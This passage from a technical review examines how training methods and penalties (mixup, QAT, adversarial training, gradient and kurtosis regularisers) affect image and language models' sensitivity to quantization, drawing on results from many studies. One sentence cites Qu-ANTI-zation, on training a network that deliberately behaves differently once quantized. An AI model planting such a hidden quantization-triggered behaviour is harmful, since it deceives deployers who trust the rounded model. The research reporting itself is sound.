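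This could account for both ends of the table. A network trained without weight decay can become almost certain of its predictions on the training images, which flattens the loss there. Label smoothing and mixup discourage this because their targets rarely or never give a class a probability of 1. *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* (2017) found that dropout pushed output probabilities on handwritten digits to 0 or 1, while label smoothing left them more spread out. Label smoothing and mixup both raised the mean eigenvalue above the baseline in all four of Kim and Kratsios's pools, and in the transformers mixup raised it from 0.02 to 23.64. MacDonald and colleagues found the same asymmetry on ResNet-18. They tested label smoothing, data augmentation, mixup and SAM, and only SAM reliably lowered sharpness.

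One of Granziol's experiments helps separate confidence from scale. Logistic regression has a single layer of weights and no normalisation, so its weights cannot grow without changing the predicted probabilities. On handwritten digits, its largest eigenvalue still rose with weight decay, from 12.26 with none to 14.17 and then 15.84 as the decay was strengthened. Confidence can therefore affect curvature even without arbitrary changes in scale. The total increase was only 29%, compared with factors of 12 and 15 in the networks Kim and Kratsios trained. But a deep network can fit its training images far more closely than logistic regression can, so the comparison does not show whether confidence or scale contributes more.

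Both explanations account for how a low eigenvalue can fail to protect a network from quantization, but not for why ResNet-18 without weight decay loses more accuracy than the baseline. Its lower starting accuracy may be part of the reason. The gap between the largest and the typical weight in each channel may also be wider, which would make the quantization grid coarser for most weights.

### Robustness to noisy images

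It might seem that a recipe which makes a network robust to one kind of disturbance would also help with others. The accuracies of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images with added random noise argue against this:

| Recipe | Accuracy on noisy images | Drop after 4-bit rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 69.39% | 0.43 |
| SAM | 67.47% | 0.42 |
| Mixup | 73.06% | 0.49 |
| No weight decay | 76.26% | 0.98 |
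| GroupNorm | 78.63% | 0.21 |
| RSC | 82.46% | 0.26 |

The network trained without weight decay scores almost seven points higher than the baseline on noisy images but loses more than twice as much as the baseline from rounding. RSC gains 13 points on noisy images, but its advantage under rounding is 0.17 points. On CIFAR-100 it gains nearly 18 points on noisy images, and its rounding drop is slightly larger than the baseline's. Input noise enters at the first layer, whereas weight errors enter at every layer, so there is no strong reason to expect a network that is robust to one to be robust to the other.

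GroupNorm does well on both measures, possibly for the same reason. Batch normalisation uses means and standard deviations stored from clean images and unrounded weights, and these no longer fit once the images or weights change. GroupNorm computes its statistics from the disturbed activations. This explanation is a conjecture, and the difference in rounding drop that it would explain is within the variation between runs.

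### Two recipes for ResNet-50 on ImageNet

The small accuracy drops on CIFAR may understate how much a training recipe can affect sensitivity to quantization. When Nagel and colleagues rounded ResNet18 on ImageNet to 4 bits with one scale per channel, accuracy fell by about 25 points, compared with less than half a point for the CIFAR-10 version. Kim and Kratsios also rounded two publicly available versions of ResNet-50, a larger convolutional network, that other developers had trained on ImageNet with unrelated recipes. They measured accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newer set of test images.

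| Checkpoint | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSB-A1 recipe | 69.0% | 68.5% | 0.4% |
| torchvision v2 recipe | 67.9% | 68.1% | 35.5% |

The two networks differ in accuracy by about one point before rounding and by less at 8 bits. At 4 bits, one is useless and the other keeps about half of its accuracy, a gap of 35 points. Seed-to-seed variation in the CIFAR pools is far smaller than that. However, the recipes differ in many settings and each was used to train only one network, so we cannot tell which setting is responsible.

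Most of the accuracy loss in the fragile network comes from its first block. Rounding only that block to 4 bits lowers accuracy by 64 points, and keeping four of the 16 blocks at 8 bits brings accuracy back to 57.9%. The first block's weights are of roughly average magnitude, so their size does not explain its sensitivity. Kim and Kratsios also ranked the blocks by the relative error of their rounded weights. The correlation between this ranking and the measured accuracy loss from each block was −0.24 in the fragile network and −0.33 in the sturdier one.

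A score that multiplies each block's average curvature by its squared rounding error did much better, with rank correlations of 0.85 in the fragile network and 0.70 in the sturdy one. Rescaling a normalised layer leaves this product unchanged. The score comes from HAWQ-V2, an existing method for deciding which blocks need more bits, and it was less reliable in the same authors' experiments on language models. The ResNet-50 results show that curvature can provide useful information about rounding once the measure includes the size of the errors. But they concern blocks within one network, and the CIFAR tables list only the raw eigenvalue, so it is unknown whether the product would also rank whole recipes.

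## Changed predictions after rounding under four ways of training

Accuracy can stay level while rounding changes many individual answers. *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment*, a 2022 study by Hu, Guo and colleagues, was an early attempt to count those changed answers and test whether the training method affects them. It covers a wider range of tasks than Kim and Kratsios, who studied classifiers, but it reports no repeated training runs, so variation between runs is unknown.

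### Eight networks and two conversion tools

The study uses two networks for each of four datasets. LeNet-1 and LeNet-5 read handwritten digits (MNIST), ResNet-20 and NiN classify CIFAR-10 photographs, and ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 sort pictures from wildlife cameras (iWildCam) into 182 classes. An LSTM and a GRU, which are recurrent networks that process text in sequence, classify IMDb film reviews as positive or negative.

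Hu and colleagues tested each network on ordinary test data and on data that differ from the training data (distribution shift). For digits and photographs, they used artificial corruptions such as fog, blur and noise. For the other datasets, they used pictures from other cameras and reviews from other websites. They count 42 shifted test sets, but this total includes the four ordinary ones and a digit corruption called "identity", which gives exactly the same results as the ordinary digits. That leaves 37 sets with a real shift.

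Two widely used tools, Google's TensorFlowLite and Apple's CoreML, each converted the networks to 8-bit integers and to 16-bit floating-point numbers, except that TensorFlowLite could not convert the recurrent networks to 8 bits. The 16-bit format is a mild test because it changes a typical weight by at most about 0.05%.

### Changed answers behind a stable accuracy

CoreML's 16-bit conversion did not change DenseNet-121's accuracy on the shifted wildlife pictures, but it changed the model's predictions for 216 of them. On foggy digits, TensorFlowLite's 8-bit conversion raised LeNet-1's accuracy by 0.78 points and changed its predictions for 542 of 10,000 images. On ordinary digits, it changed only 14 predictions.

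Hu and colleagues report more disagreements on shifted than on ordinary data in 241 of 294 comparisons. The iWildCam comparisons in this total are unreliable because the shifted set is larger than the ordinary one and the study compares raw counts. The comparisons on artificially corrupted images don't have this problem because each corrupted set has as many images as the original.

The main exception is CIFAR-10 with TensorFlowLite at 8 bits. Rounding changed 456 of ResNet-20's predictions on ordinary photographs, more than on 18 of the 19 corrupted sets. It changed 514 of NiN's predictions on ordinary photographs, between 51 and 164 on fifteen corrupted sets, and between 604 and 883 on the other four. Those four, snow, spatter, speckle noise and zoom blur, are the last four alphabetically, and none has an unusually high count at 16 bits. The jump may therefore come from a difference between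 test runs, so these results are weak evidence about either shift or training.

### DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50

Before rounding, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 were almost equally accurate on ordinary iWildCam pictures, at 76.0% and 75.8%. Rounding affected them differently, and one had the largest accuracy loss in the study. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points and the share of the 8,154 pictures whose predicted class changed.

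| Conversion | DenseNet-121: accuracy | DenseNet-121: changed | ResNet-50: accuracy | ResNet-50: changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlowLite, 8-bit | −18.96 | 34.7% | 0.00 | 4.0% |
| CoreML, 8-bit | −8.34 | 25.0% | −0.21 | 2.8% |
| TensorFlowLite, 16-bit | −0.12 | 2.0% | −0.11 | 2.3% |
| CoreML, 16-bit | +0.04 | 0.4% | +0.06 | 0.2% |

DenseNet-121 loses accuracy with both 8-bit tools, so the tool cannot be the only cause. But it loses more than twice as much with TensorFlowLite as with CoreML. A later experiment in the same study shows that architecture is not a sufficient explanation either. Hu and colleagues took the inputs on which the original and quantized networks gave different predictions, added them to the training data, and trained each network for a few more passes. Afterwards, the CoreML 8-bit version of DenseNet-121 gave a different prediction from its original on only 7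 ordinary pictures, down from 2,035. With TensorFlowLite, the number rose from 2,830 to 3,319.

The same architecture can therefore be barely affected by one 8-bit conversion and badly affected by another, and a little extra training can change which conversion affects it more. This may be because some of TensorFlowLite's 8-bit modes round activations as well as weights. Results from one DenseNet-121 and one ResNet-50 can't show that either design is generally more sensitive to quantization than the other.

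Weight rounding is probably not the only source of disagreement in the 16-bit results. Both tools used 16-bit floating-point numbers, but an average of 75 of ResNet-20's answers per CIFAR-10 test set changed with TensorFlowLite and 19 with CoreML. The TensorFlowLite networks ran on an Intel server and the CoreML networks on a MacBook, and software that adds numbers in a different order can produce slightly different scores. In *Chinese Decision* (2026), which describes language models that choose among given options, switching only the software changed the 4-billion-parameter model's top choice in 0.83% of 1,200 decisions. Switching only the precision, from 16 to 8 bits, changed it in the same percentage of decisions.

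### The four training methods

Hu and colleagues compared standard training with QAT, mixup and adversarial training, which adds training inputs altered slightly to make the network err. For each dataset, they report accuracy changes for only one of the two networks. The networks reported are LeNet-5, ResNet-20, ResNet-50 and the LSTM. The table shows the absolute change in accuracy after rounding, in percentage points, averaged over the ordinary and shifted test sets. It omits the LSTM, which they did not train with QAT and whose accuracy never changed by more than 0.08 points.

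| Dataset and conversion | Standard | QAT | Adversarial | Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, TensorFlowLite 8-bit | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| MNIST, TensorFlowLite 16-bit | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| MNIST, CoreML 8-bit | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| MNIST, CoreML 16-bit | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10, TensorFlowLite 8-bit | 0.20 | 0.77 | 1.02 | 1.48 |
| CIFAR-10, TensorFlowLite 16-bit | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
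| CIFAR-10, CoreML 8-bit | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10, CoreML 16-bit | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| iWildCam, TensorFlowLite 8-bit | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| iWildCam, TensorFlowLite 16-bit | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| iWildCam, CoreML 8-bit | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.62 |
| iWildCam, CoreML 16-bit | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that QAT produces the most stable networks. It has the smallest change, or ties for it, in 8 of the 12 rows. Its average change over all rows is 0.16 points, compared with 0.23 for standard training. This difference in averages comes almost entirely from CIFAR-10 with CoreML at 8 bits. Without that row, both average 0.17. In the five other 8-bit rows, the average change is slightly larger for QAT than for standard training (0.31 against 0.24).

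The decisive row comes from one conversion of one ResNet-20. Its accuracy fell by 2.67 points on images with Gaussian noise, rose by 1.98 on images with zoom blur, and rose by 0.36 on ordinary photographs. The average change of 0.89 points includes gains as well as losses as instability. If gains and losses offset each other, the average is a loss of 0.38 points. The twenty test sets are versions of the same photographs, so their results are not independent.

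TensorFlowLite, also at 8 bits, almost reverses the order of the same four networks. On CIFAR-10, standard training has the smallest change and all three alternatives do much worse, mixup most of all. QAT's poor result is especially surprising because Hu and colleagues used TensorFlow's own version, which is designed to prepare networks for this kind of conversion. However, they had to exclude layers that the software did not support, such as batch normalisation, and this may have made QAT less effective.

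The disagreement counts favour QAT somewhat more. QAT reduced disagreements on shifted data with TensorFlowLite, whereas mixup increased them on artificially corrupted images. On the natural shifts, all three alternatives reduced disagreements with both tools. QAT can reduce disagreements and still increase the accuracy change if most of the remaining disagreements shift accuracy in the same direction. The study supports QAT as a reasonable first choice, but without repeated training runs, differences of a tenth of a point are weak evidence of a difference between the methods.

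### Adversarial training with fewer bits

Adversarial training looks harmless in much of the table, and on iWildCam it even seems to help. With fewer bits the picture changes. Song, Fallon and Li (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks*, rounded only the weights, to 3 bits. They used a four-layer convolutional network for MNIST and a wide residual network for CIFAR-10, and measured accuracy on unaltered images:

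| Training | MNIST, before | MNIST, after | CIFAR-10, before | CIFAR-10, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.17% | 98.97% | 95.00% | 47.92% |
| Adversarial | 98.40% | 42.69% | 87.27% | 19.84% |
| Feedback learning | 99.17% | 98.99% | 93.77% | 90.14% |

On MNIST, rounding the weights to 3 bits lowered accuracy by 0.2 points without adversarial training and by 56 points with it. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network's accuracy after rounding was not far above the 10% expected from guessing. On a symmetric grid that extends to the largest weight, the step at 3 bits is about 42 times as large as at 8 bits, so a weakness that doesn't show up in an 8-bit test could easily appear at 3 bits.

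Song and colleagues traced part of the problem to the weight errors. For each layer, they computed the most that the error matrix (the rounded weights minus the originals) can stretch an input vector. On MNIST, this factor was highest after adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, it was above 2 in the last layer of the adversarially trained network and lower in the last layers of the other two. That fits the results, but in the earlier CIFAR-10 layers they examined, the factor was higher after feedback learning, which produced the most robust network.

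Feedback learning retrains a standard network on generated examples chosen to move its decision boundaries away from the data. Its success suggests that wider margins can protect against coarse rounding. Adversarial training also aims to keep small input changes from crossing a boundary, but it made networks more sensitive to rounding. Robustness to altered inputs evidently does not guarantee robustness to altered weights, as the noisy-image results of Kim and Kratsios also suggested.

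*A Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness* (2021) likewise found that adversarially trained networks lose more accuracy after quantization, but reported that a careful choice of quantization settings restores much of their robustness. Adding QAT does not reliably help. Song and colleagues found that adversarial training did worse with QAT than without it. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness* (2024) found that combining the two can sharply reduce accuracy when starting from a network that has not been adversarially trained.

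### Why disagreements have small margins

Rounding should mainly change answers with small margins, as it does in multiple-choice tests of language models.

To test this, Hu and colleagues paired the disagreements with an equal number of randomly chosen inputs on which both copies agreed. They trained simple classifiers, each using a single measure of uncertainty, to distinguish the two groups. The difference between the top two probabilities worked best in 27 of 30 cases. For ResNet-20, it gave an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.95, which means a randomly chosen disagreement looked more uncertain than a randomly chosen agreement 95% of the time.

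This margin works better than entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over all classes. Suppose one image has probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and another has 0.50 for one class and 0.10 for each of five others. The second has the higher entropy (1.50 against 0.74), but the prediction for the first is much closer to changing.

Margins explain changed predictions less well when rounding disturbs the network more. For DenseNet-121, where 8-bit rounding changed a quarter to a third of the predictions, the AUC averaged 0.77 across training methods, compared with 0.97 for ResNet-50. Hu and colleagues also found 238 disagreements in which the original network's margin was above 0.95. All came from TensorFlowLite at 8 bits, and 226 were on CIFAR-10, where that tool's results were already odd.

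Training can change which images have small margins and are therefore fragile. After the extra training on disagreements, ResNet-50 had 462 disagreements on ordinary pictures, compared with 469 before, but only 24 appeared both times. Training had moved the boundaries closer to other images.

*The Vulnerability Window* gives a formula for the effect of margins in reward models. If rounding adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to a margin m, then

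probability of a changed decision = Φ(−|m| / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability is about 31% when the margin is half of σ, 16% when it equals σ and 2% when it is twice σ. The formula predicted too many changes in all 30 settings with ordinary reward models. For one language model that gave its verdict as text, it predicted 23.6% when the true figure was 37.6%. It is therefore more useful for understanding which decisions are at risk than for predicting how many will change.

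### Training that changes confidence

Mixup and label smoothing usually make a classifier less confident, which brings the top two probabilities closer together. This doesn't necessarily make its predictions more likely to change when the weights are rounded.

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, derived an approximation that explains why. It measures margins in scores (the logarithms of the probabilities) instead of in the probabilities themselves. If rounding moves an input's margin by d towards the boundary, the answer changes when the margin was smaller than d. For small d, the share of inputs in that range is roughly d times the density of margins at zero. About half of all shifts go the other way, so

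share of changed answers ≈ ½ × (density of margins at zero) × (average size of the shift).

Doubling every score, as in the earlier example of a doubled final layer, doubles each shift and halves the density of margins near zero, so their product stays the same. On five collections of text, typical ratios of observed changes to those predicted by the approximation were between 0.93 and 1.09.

A change in confidence therefore matters only if it alters margins relative to the noise from rounding. Mixup could do this, since it changes what the network learns as well as how confident it is. Testing this would require measuring the margins and the shifts in networks trained with and without mixup. A monitoring rule that flags every input with a probability margin below 0.2 will probably flag more inputs after mixup, even if rounding changes no more answers.

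### Changed answers in recent language models

More recent studies find the same pattern in language models. In *The Vulnerability Window*, 4-bit weights changed 1.1% to 12.3% of the main reward models' decisions. In one model with a billion parameters, 119 of 2,985 decisions changed, 60 from right to wrong and 59 from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by only 0.03 percentage points. Larger models were more stable. Within one family, the share of decisions with margins below twice the noise fell from 24.9% at 0.6 billion parameters to 7.0% at 8 billion, and the share that changed fell from 6.8% to 1.2%.

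Some predictions change even without rounding. *Exact on Paper* (2026) compared the effect of 8-bit floating-point weights with that of processing the same requests in a different order. On the mathematics test MATH500, reordering changed whether the answer was correct for 5.9% to 6.3% of problems, and the 8-bit weights did so for 7.1%. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, the figures were 0.3% to 0.4% for reordering and 2.6% for the 8-bit weights. A count of changed answers is therefore a much better measure of rounding's effect on MMLU than on MATH500.

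These studies mostly vary the model, the quantizer or the task. Two others examine the effect of QAT. Felicio tested versions of Gemma-3 with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters that Google had trained for a particular 4-bit format. Rounding these QAT versions to that format changed the most likely next token at 0.55 to 0.77 times as many positions in the test texts as rounding the ordinary versions did.

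Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* that QAT can itself change a model's behaviour. They compared QAT of a finished 49-billion-parameter model with distillation, which trains the rounded copy to reproduce the original's output probabilities. They measured drift using the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

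| Model | Loss on held-out text | KL divergence from original |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit | 0.408 | 0 |
| 4-bit after QAT | 0.408 | 0.311 |
| 4-bit after distillation | 0.416 | 0.004 |

QAT restored the original loss, but the model's output probabilities clearly differed from the original's. Hu and colleagues could not have detected this difference because they compared each QAT network with its own unrounded copy rather than with the standard network. A QAT network may therefore be stable by their measure and still change many answers when it replaces an existing model.

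*Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) showed that someone who controls the training can deliberately produce a network that behaves differently once quantized.

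## Penalties designed to make weights tolerate rounding

Apart from QAT, researchers developed the training methods described so far for purposes other than making weights tolerate rounding. Another approach adds a penalty to the training loss that estimates how much rounding could degrade the network. QAT simulates one bit width, but a penalty that doesn't depend on the bit width could produce a single set of weights that works at several. *Gradient ℓ1 Regularization for Quantization Robustness* (Alizadeh, Behboodi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a phone app that runs its network at full precision when the battery is above 80% and at 4 bits when it is below 20%.

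### The first-order bound

Their penalty comes from g·δ, the first-order term in the expansion of the loss. If the quantizer clips nothing, each rounding error δᵢ lies between −s/2 and s/2, where s is the step. The product gᵢδᵢ is then at most (s/2)|gᵢ|, which it reaches when the error has its full size and the same sign as the gradient. All the errors could do this at once, so

largest possible g·δ = (s/2) · (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|) = (s/2) · ‖g‖₁.

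The sum of absolute values, ‖g‖₁, is the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. Suppose three weights have gradients of 0.4, −0.2 and 0.1 and share a step of 0.1. The worst rounding errors are +0.05, −0.05 and +0.05, which raise the loss by 0.020 + 0.010 + 0.005 = 0.035. The formula gives the same result, 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035.

The step only multiplies the norm, so reducing the norm lowers the bound at every bit width. Alizadeh and colleagues therefore train on

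L + λ · (‖gradient for the weights‖₁ + ‖gradient for the activations‖₁),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The second norm is there because they round activations too.

The bound is very pessimistic. If the errors are independent and uniform, g·δ has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of (s/√12) · ‖g‖₂, which is 0.013 in the example. Here ‖g‖₂ is the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares. With n equally large gradients, the bound is √(3n) times the standard deviation, or more than 5,000 times for a network with 11 million weights. Alizadeh and colleagues prefer the ℓ1 norm because a small ℓ2 norm can't guarantee a small worst case in a large network. But the ℓ2 norm determines the typical size of g·δ when the errors are random, so the evidence for preferring ℓ1 comes mainly from their experiments.

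### Second derivatives and late training

Reducing the penalty by gradient descent requires its derivatives. Changing weight wⱼ changes |gᵢ| at the rate sign(gᵢ) · Hᵢⱼ, where H is the Hessian, so the gradient of ‖g‖₁ is H · sign(g). Software can compute this product without storing H by differentiating through the gradient calculation, but this slows training. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, one pass through the data took 4 hours 45 minutes with the penalty and 33 minutes without it.

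Alizadeh and colleagues applied the penalty only during the last 15 epochs or in a separate fine-tuning phase. The gradient norm already falls during ordinary training, so starting earlier would add computation for little benefit. They searched for a penalty strength that did not reduce full-precision accuracy, and they did not round the network's weights during this search.

### Curvature near a minimum

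At an exact minimum, the first-order bound and the penalty are both zero whatever the curvature, but rounding can still raise the loss. An error of 0.05 in one weight raises the loss by 0.00125 if the curvature is 1 and by 1.25 if the curvature is 1,000.

In *HERO*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2021) calculated how much rounding error a network is guaranteed to tolerate when its gradient is zero. To second order, the loss can rise by c only if at least one weight moves by √(2c / (nv)) or more, where n is the number of weights and v is the Hessian's largest eigenvalue. This tolerance can be tiny if v is large. Alizadeh and colleagues recognised this problem, but computing the worst second-order change is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known, and they found no approximation that would work as a penalty. However, they showed that the first-order term correlated strongly with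 the actual rise in loss when they added noise of 4-bit size to a ResNet-18's weights.

The penalty works near a minimum possibly because training computes gradients on small batches, and these gradients can be large even when they cancel over the whole dataset. With a cross-entropy loss, the spread of gradients between examples is related to the curvature, so shrinking every batch's gradient may also flatten the loss.

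*HERO* penalises curvature more directly, by measuring how much the gradient changes after a small change to the weights. On CIFAR-10, rounding only the weights of MobileNetV2 (a compact network for phones) to 4 bits lowered accuracy from 92.45% to 85.88% after ordinary training, from 92.52% to 87.34% with the gradient penalty, and from 95.03% to 93.45% with HERO. Most of HERO's advantage came from a step borrowed from sharpness-aware minimisation. That step alone gave 94.06% before rounding and 91.61% after.

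*Symmetry Regularization and Saturating Nonlinearity for Robust Quantization* (Park, Jang and Park, 2022) reports that the gradient penalty became unstable on MobileNetV2 and V3. Yang and colleagues found that the penalty can work on MobileNetV2 with small images, but the benefit was modest.

### Results for the gradient penalty

Alizadeh and colleagues compared their penalty with ordinary training, a penalty on the gradient's ℓ2 norm, Defensive Quantization (explained below) and QAT applied as fine-tuning. They tested ResNet-18 and a simpler VGG-style convolutional network on CIFAR-10, varying the bit width of the weights while keeping activations at 4 bits. The QAT row uses a separately trained network for each bit width.

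| Training | VGG, unrounded | VGG, 8-bit weights | VGG, 4-bit weights | ResNet-18, unrounded | ResNet-18, 8-bit weights | ResNet-18, 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.49% | 79.10% | 11.47% | 93.54% | 85.51% | 83.98% |
| Defensive Quantization | 91.51% | 86.30% | 30.86% | 92.46% | 83.31% | 82.47% |
| ℓ2 gradient penalty | 91.88% | 86.64% | 63.93% | 93.31% | 84.50% | 83.82% |
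| ℓ1 gradient penalty | 92.63% | 89.74% | 85.99% | 93.36% | 88.70% | 87.62% |
| QAT | – | 91.28% | 89.79% | – | 89.10% | 89.98% |

When weights go from 8 bits to 4, the VGG network loses 68 points of accuracy after ordinary training but less than 4 with the ℓ1 penalty, which is strong evidence that the penalty helps the network tolerate weight rounding. ResNet-18 loses 1.5 points after ordinary training and 1.1 with the penalty. The penalised ResNet-18 is 3.6 points ahead at 4 bits, but it is already 3.2 points ahead at 8 bits, where weight rounding does little harm. Most of its advantage probably comes from tolerating rounded activations.

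On ImageNet, the same study gave weights and activations equal precision:

| ResNet-18 training | Unrounded | 8-bit | 6-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.70% | 69.20% | 63.80% | 0.30% |
| Defensive Quantization | 68.28% | 67.76% | 62.31% | 0.24% |
| ℓ2 gradient penalty | 68.34% | 68.02% | 64.52% | 0.19% |
| ℓ1 gradient penalty | 70.07% | 69.92% | 66.39% | 0.22% |
| ℓ1 penalty, stronger | 64.02% | 63.76% | 61.19% | 55.32% |
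| QAT | – | 70.06% | 69.63% | 57.50% |

At its normal strength, the ℓ1 penalty helps at 6 bits but fails completely at 4 bits. A stronger penalty works at 4 bits but lowers full-precision accuracy by almost six points.

### Limiting how far errors grow

*Defensive Quantization* (Lin, Gan and Han, 2019) addresses how an error can grow after it enters the network. The method's main purpose is to protect against images that an attacker has altered slightly. A layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch the difference between two inputs. The constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the individual layers' constants, so twenty layers that each stretch a difference by up to 1.1 could together stretch it by up to 6.7.

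Rounding can make this growth worse. Two activations that differ slightly may round to the same level, which removes the difference, or to neighbouring levels, which widens it to a full step. Lin and colleagues found that 3-bit rounding reduced the effect of small alterations to an image but increased the effect of larger ones.

For a linear layer, the Lipschitz constant is the largest singular value of the weight matrix W. The singular values σ are the factors by which W stretches inputs along its principal directions. The penalty, summed over layers, is

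(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖² = (β/2) · Σ (σ² − 1)²,

where β sets the strength and I is the identity matrix. It pulls every singular value towards 1, including those below 1, which do not amplify anything.

Lin and colleagues tested the penalty on a wide residual network with rounded activations. At 4 bits, it raised accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images from 93.9% to 95.8%, and on altered images from 19.0% to 49.8%. At 1 bit, it raised accuracy on ordinary images from 42.0% to 95.8%. However, these networks were trained with the rounding in place, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of rounding a network's weights after training.

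Alizadeh and colleagues ran that test, and the penalty helped only the VGG network (see the tables above). They suggest that forcing all singular values towards 1 is too strict and hinders training. The penalty is also inexact for convolutions, because it treats a convolution's weights as an ordinary matrix, whose singular values can differ from the true stretching factors. *A Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness* later used the Lipschitz constant to measure which layers are most sensitive to error.

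### Spreading the weights evenly

In *Robust Quantization* (2020), Shkolnik, Chmiel and colleagues tried to reduce the rounding errors themselves by spreading the weights more evenly. Trained weights usually cluster around zero with a few far from it, so an evenly spaced grid has many levels where there are few weights. Uniformly distributed weights use all the levels equally. For 4-bit weights with standard deviation σ, the mean squared error is about 0.0039σ² for a uniform distribution and, even with the best clipping threshold, 0.0105σ² for a normal one.

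The penalty uses kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are:

Kurt(W) = average of ((w − μ) / σ)⁴,

where μ is the mean weight in the layer. Kurtosis is 1.8 for a uniform distribution, 3 for a normal one and 6 for a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. With L₀ for the ordinary loss, the training loss becomes

L₀ + λ · average over layers of (Kurt(W) − 1.8)².

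Multiplying all of a layer's weights by the same number doesn't change their kurtosis. Training therefore can't reduce the penalty through the kind of rescaling that makes a normalised layer look flatter without making it more robust.

The following ImageNet results are for rounding only the weights:

| Network | Training | Unrounded | 4-bit | 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 69.7% | 62.6% | 52.4% |
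| ResNet-18 | Kurtosis penalty | 70.3% | 68.3% | 62.6% |
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 76.1% | 71.8% | 62.9% |
| ResNet-50 | Kurtosis penalty | 76.3% | 75.6% | 73.6% |
| MobileNet-V2 | Ordinary | 71.8% | 60.4% | 31.8% |
| MobileNet-V2 | Kurtosis penalty | 71.3% | 67.6% | 56.6% |

The penalised networks started from published pretrained ones and trained for another 49 to 83 passes over the training data. Shkolnik and colleagues don't mention giving the ordinary networks the same extra training, so part of the gain may come from the longer training.

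A uniform distribution should also make accuracy less sensitive to the choice of step, which matters for chips that allow only certain steps. When the step had to be a power of two, 4-bit accuracy fell by 8.2 points in the ordinary ResNet-50 and by 1.4 in the penalised one. But the penalised ResNet-18 lost slightly more than the ordinary one (2.1 points against 1.2), though it remained more accurate.

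Park and colleagues tested the kurtosis penalty on MobileNet-V2 with CIFAR-100. At 3-bit weight precision, accuracy was 71.26% with the penalty and 66.81% without it. The standard deviations were 0.47 and 0.86 points. At 4 bits, accuracy was 74.22% with the penalty and 73.32% without it. They left out the best and worst of ten runs, which understates the spread, but the 3-bit difference is too large for that to explain it.

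Kurtosis measures evenness of spread only indirectly, as *Quantization Aware Training, ERNIE and Kurtosis Regularizer* (2021) points out. A layer with four ninths of its weights at zero and the rest split equally between +c and −c has a kurtosis of 1.8, the same as a uniform distribution. The penalty can also miss a rare outlier. Adding one weight ten standard deviations from the mean to a million uniform weights raises kurtosis only from 1.80 to 1.81, but it increases the error variance about 33-fold if the largest weight sets the step. *R2 Loss* (2023) reports that networks trained with the kurtosis penalty still have wide weight ranges, and claims better results from penalising the range itself.

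Later work adapted the idea to language models. In *Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization*, Nrusimha, Mishra and colleagues (2024) trained a billion-parameter model while simulating 4-bit rounding of each layer's inputs. This controlled the outliers in the activations but produced large weights, making the weights harder to round. Restricting the weights directly, such as by limiting the largest one, gave much worse results or made training unstable. Penalising the kurtosis of each layer's outputs worked better, because large weights tend to produce outliers there. *KurTail* (2025) also uses kurtosis for language models, to make weights and activations more uniform.

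### The rounding method changes the size of the benefit

Shkolnik and colleagues' 4-bit ResNet-18 reached 66.9% accuracy, which they compared with the 0.22% and 55.32% that Alizadeh and colleagues had reported for the gradient penalty. The comparison is unfair because the two studies used different quantizers. With Shkolnik and colleagues' quantizer, even the network trained without a penalty reached 59.8%.

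The next table gives results for ResNet-18 on ImageNet with 4-bit weights and activations. Park and colleagues used their own training method, which makes weights symmetric around zero and squashes large ones. They designed it to work with a variant of sharpness-aware minimisation. They kept the first and last layers at 8 bits.

| Study | Rounding method | Ordinary training | Training for robustness |
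|---|---|---|---|
| Alizadeh and colleagues | Simple uniform rounding | 0.30% | 55.32% (stronger ℓ1 penalty) |
| Shkolnik and colleagues | LAPQ | 59.8% | 66.9% (kurtosis penalty) |
| Park and colleagues | ACIQ | 38.46% | 66.65% |
| Park and colleagues | AdaQuant | 67.67% | 69.35% |
| Park and colleagues | QDrop | 68.91% | 69.93% |

ACIQ calculates a clipping threshold from a formula, while AdaQuant and QDrop tune the rounding on a small calibration set. In the study by Park and colleagues, the benefit of special training shrinks from 28 points with ACIQ to one point with QDrop. With QDrop, the ordinarily trained network also beats the penalised networks from the two earlier studies. The large gains from 2020 therefore partly reflect the rounding methods of the time. Training still matters at very low precision. With 2-bit weights in MobileNet-V2, QDrop gave 48.68% after ordinary training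 and 61.68% after Park and colleagues' training.

### One set of weights for several bit widths

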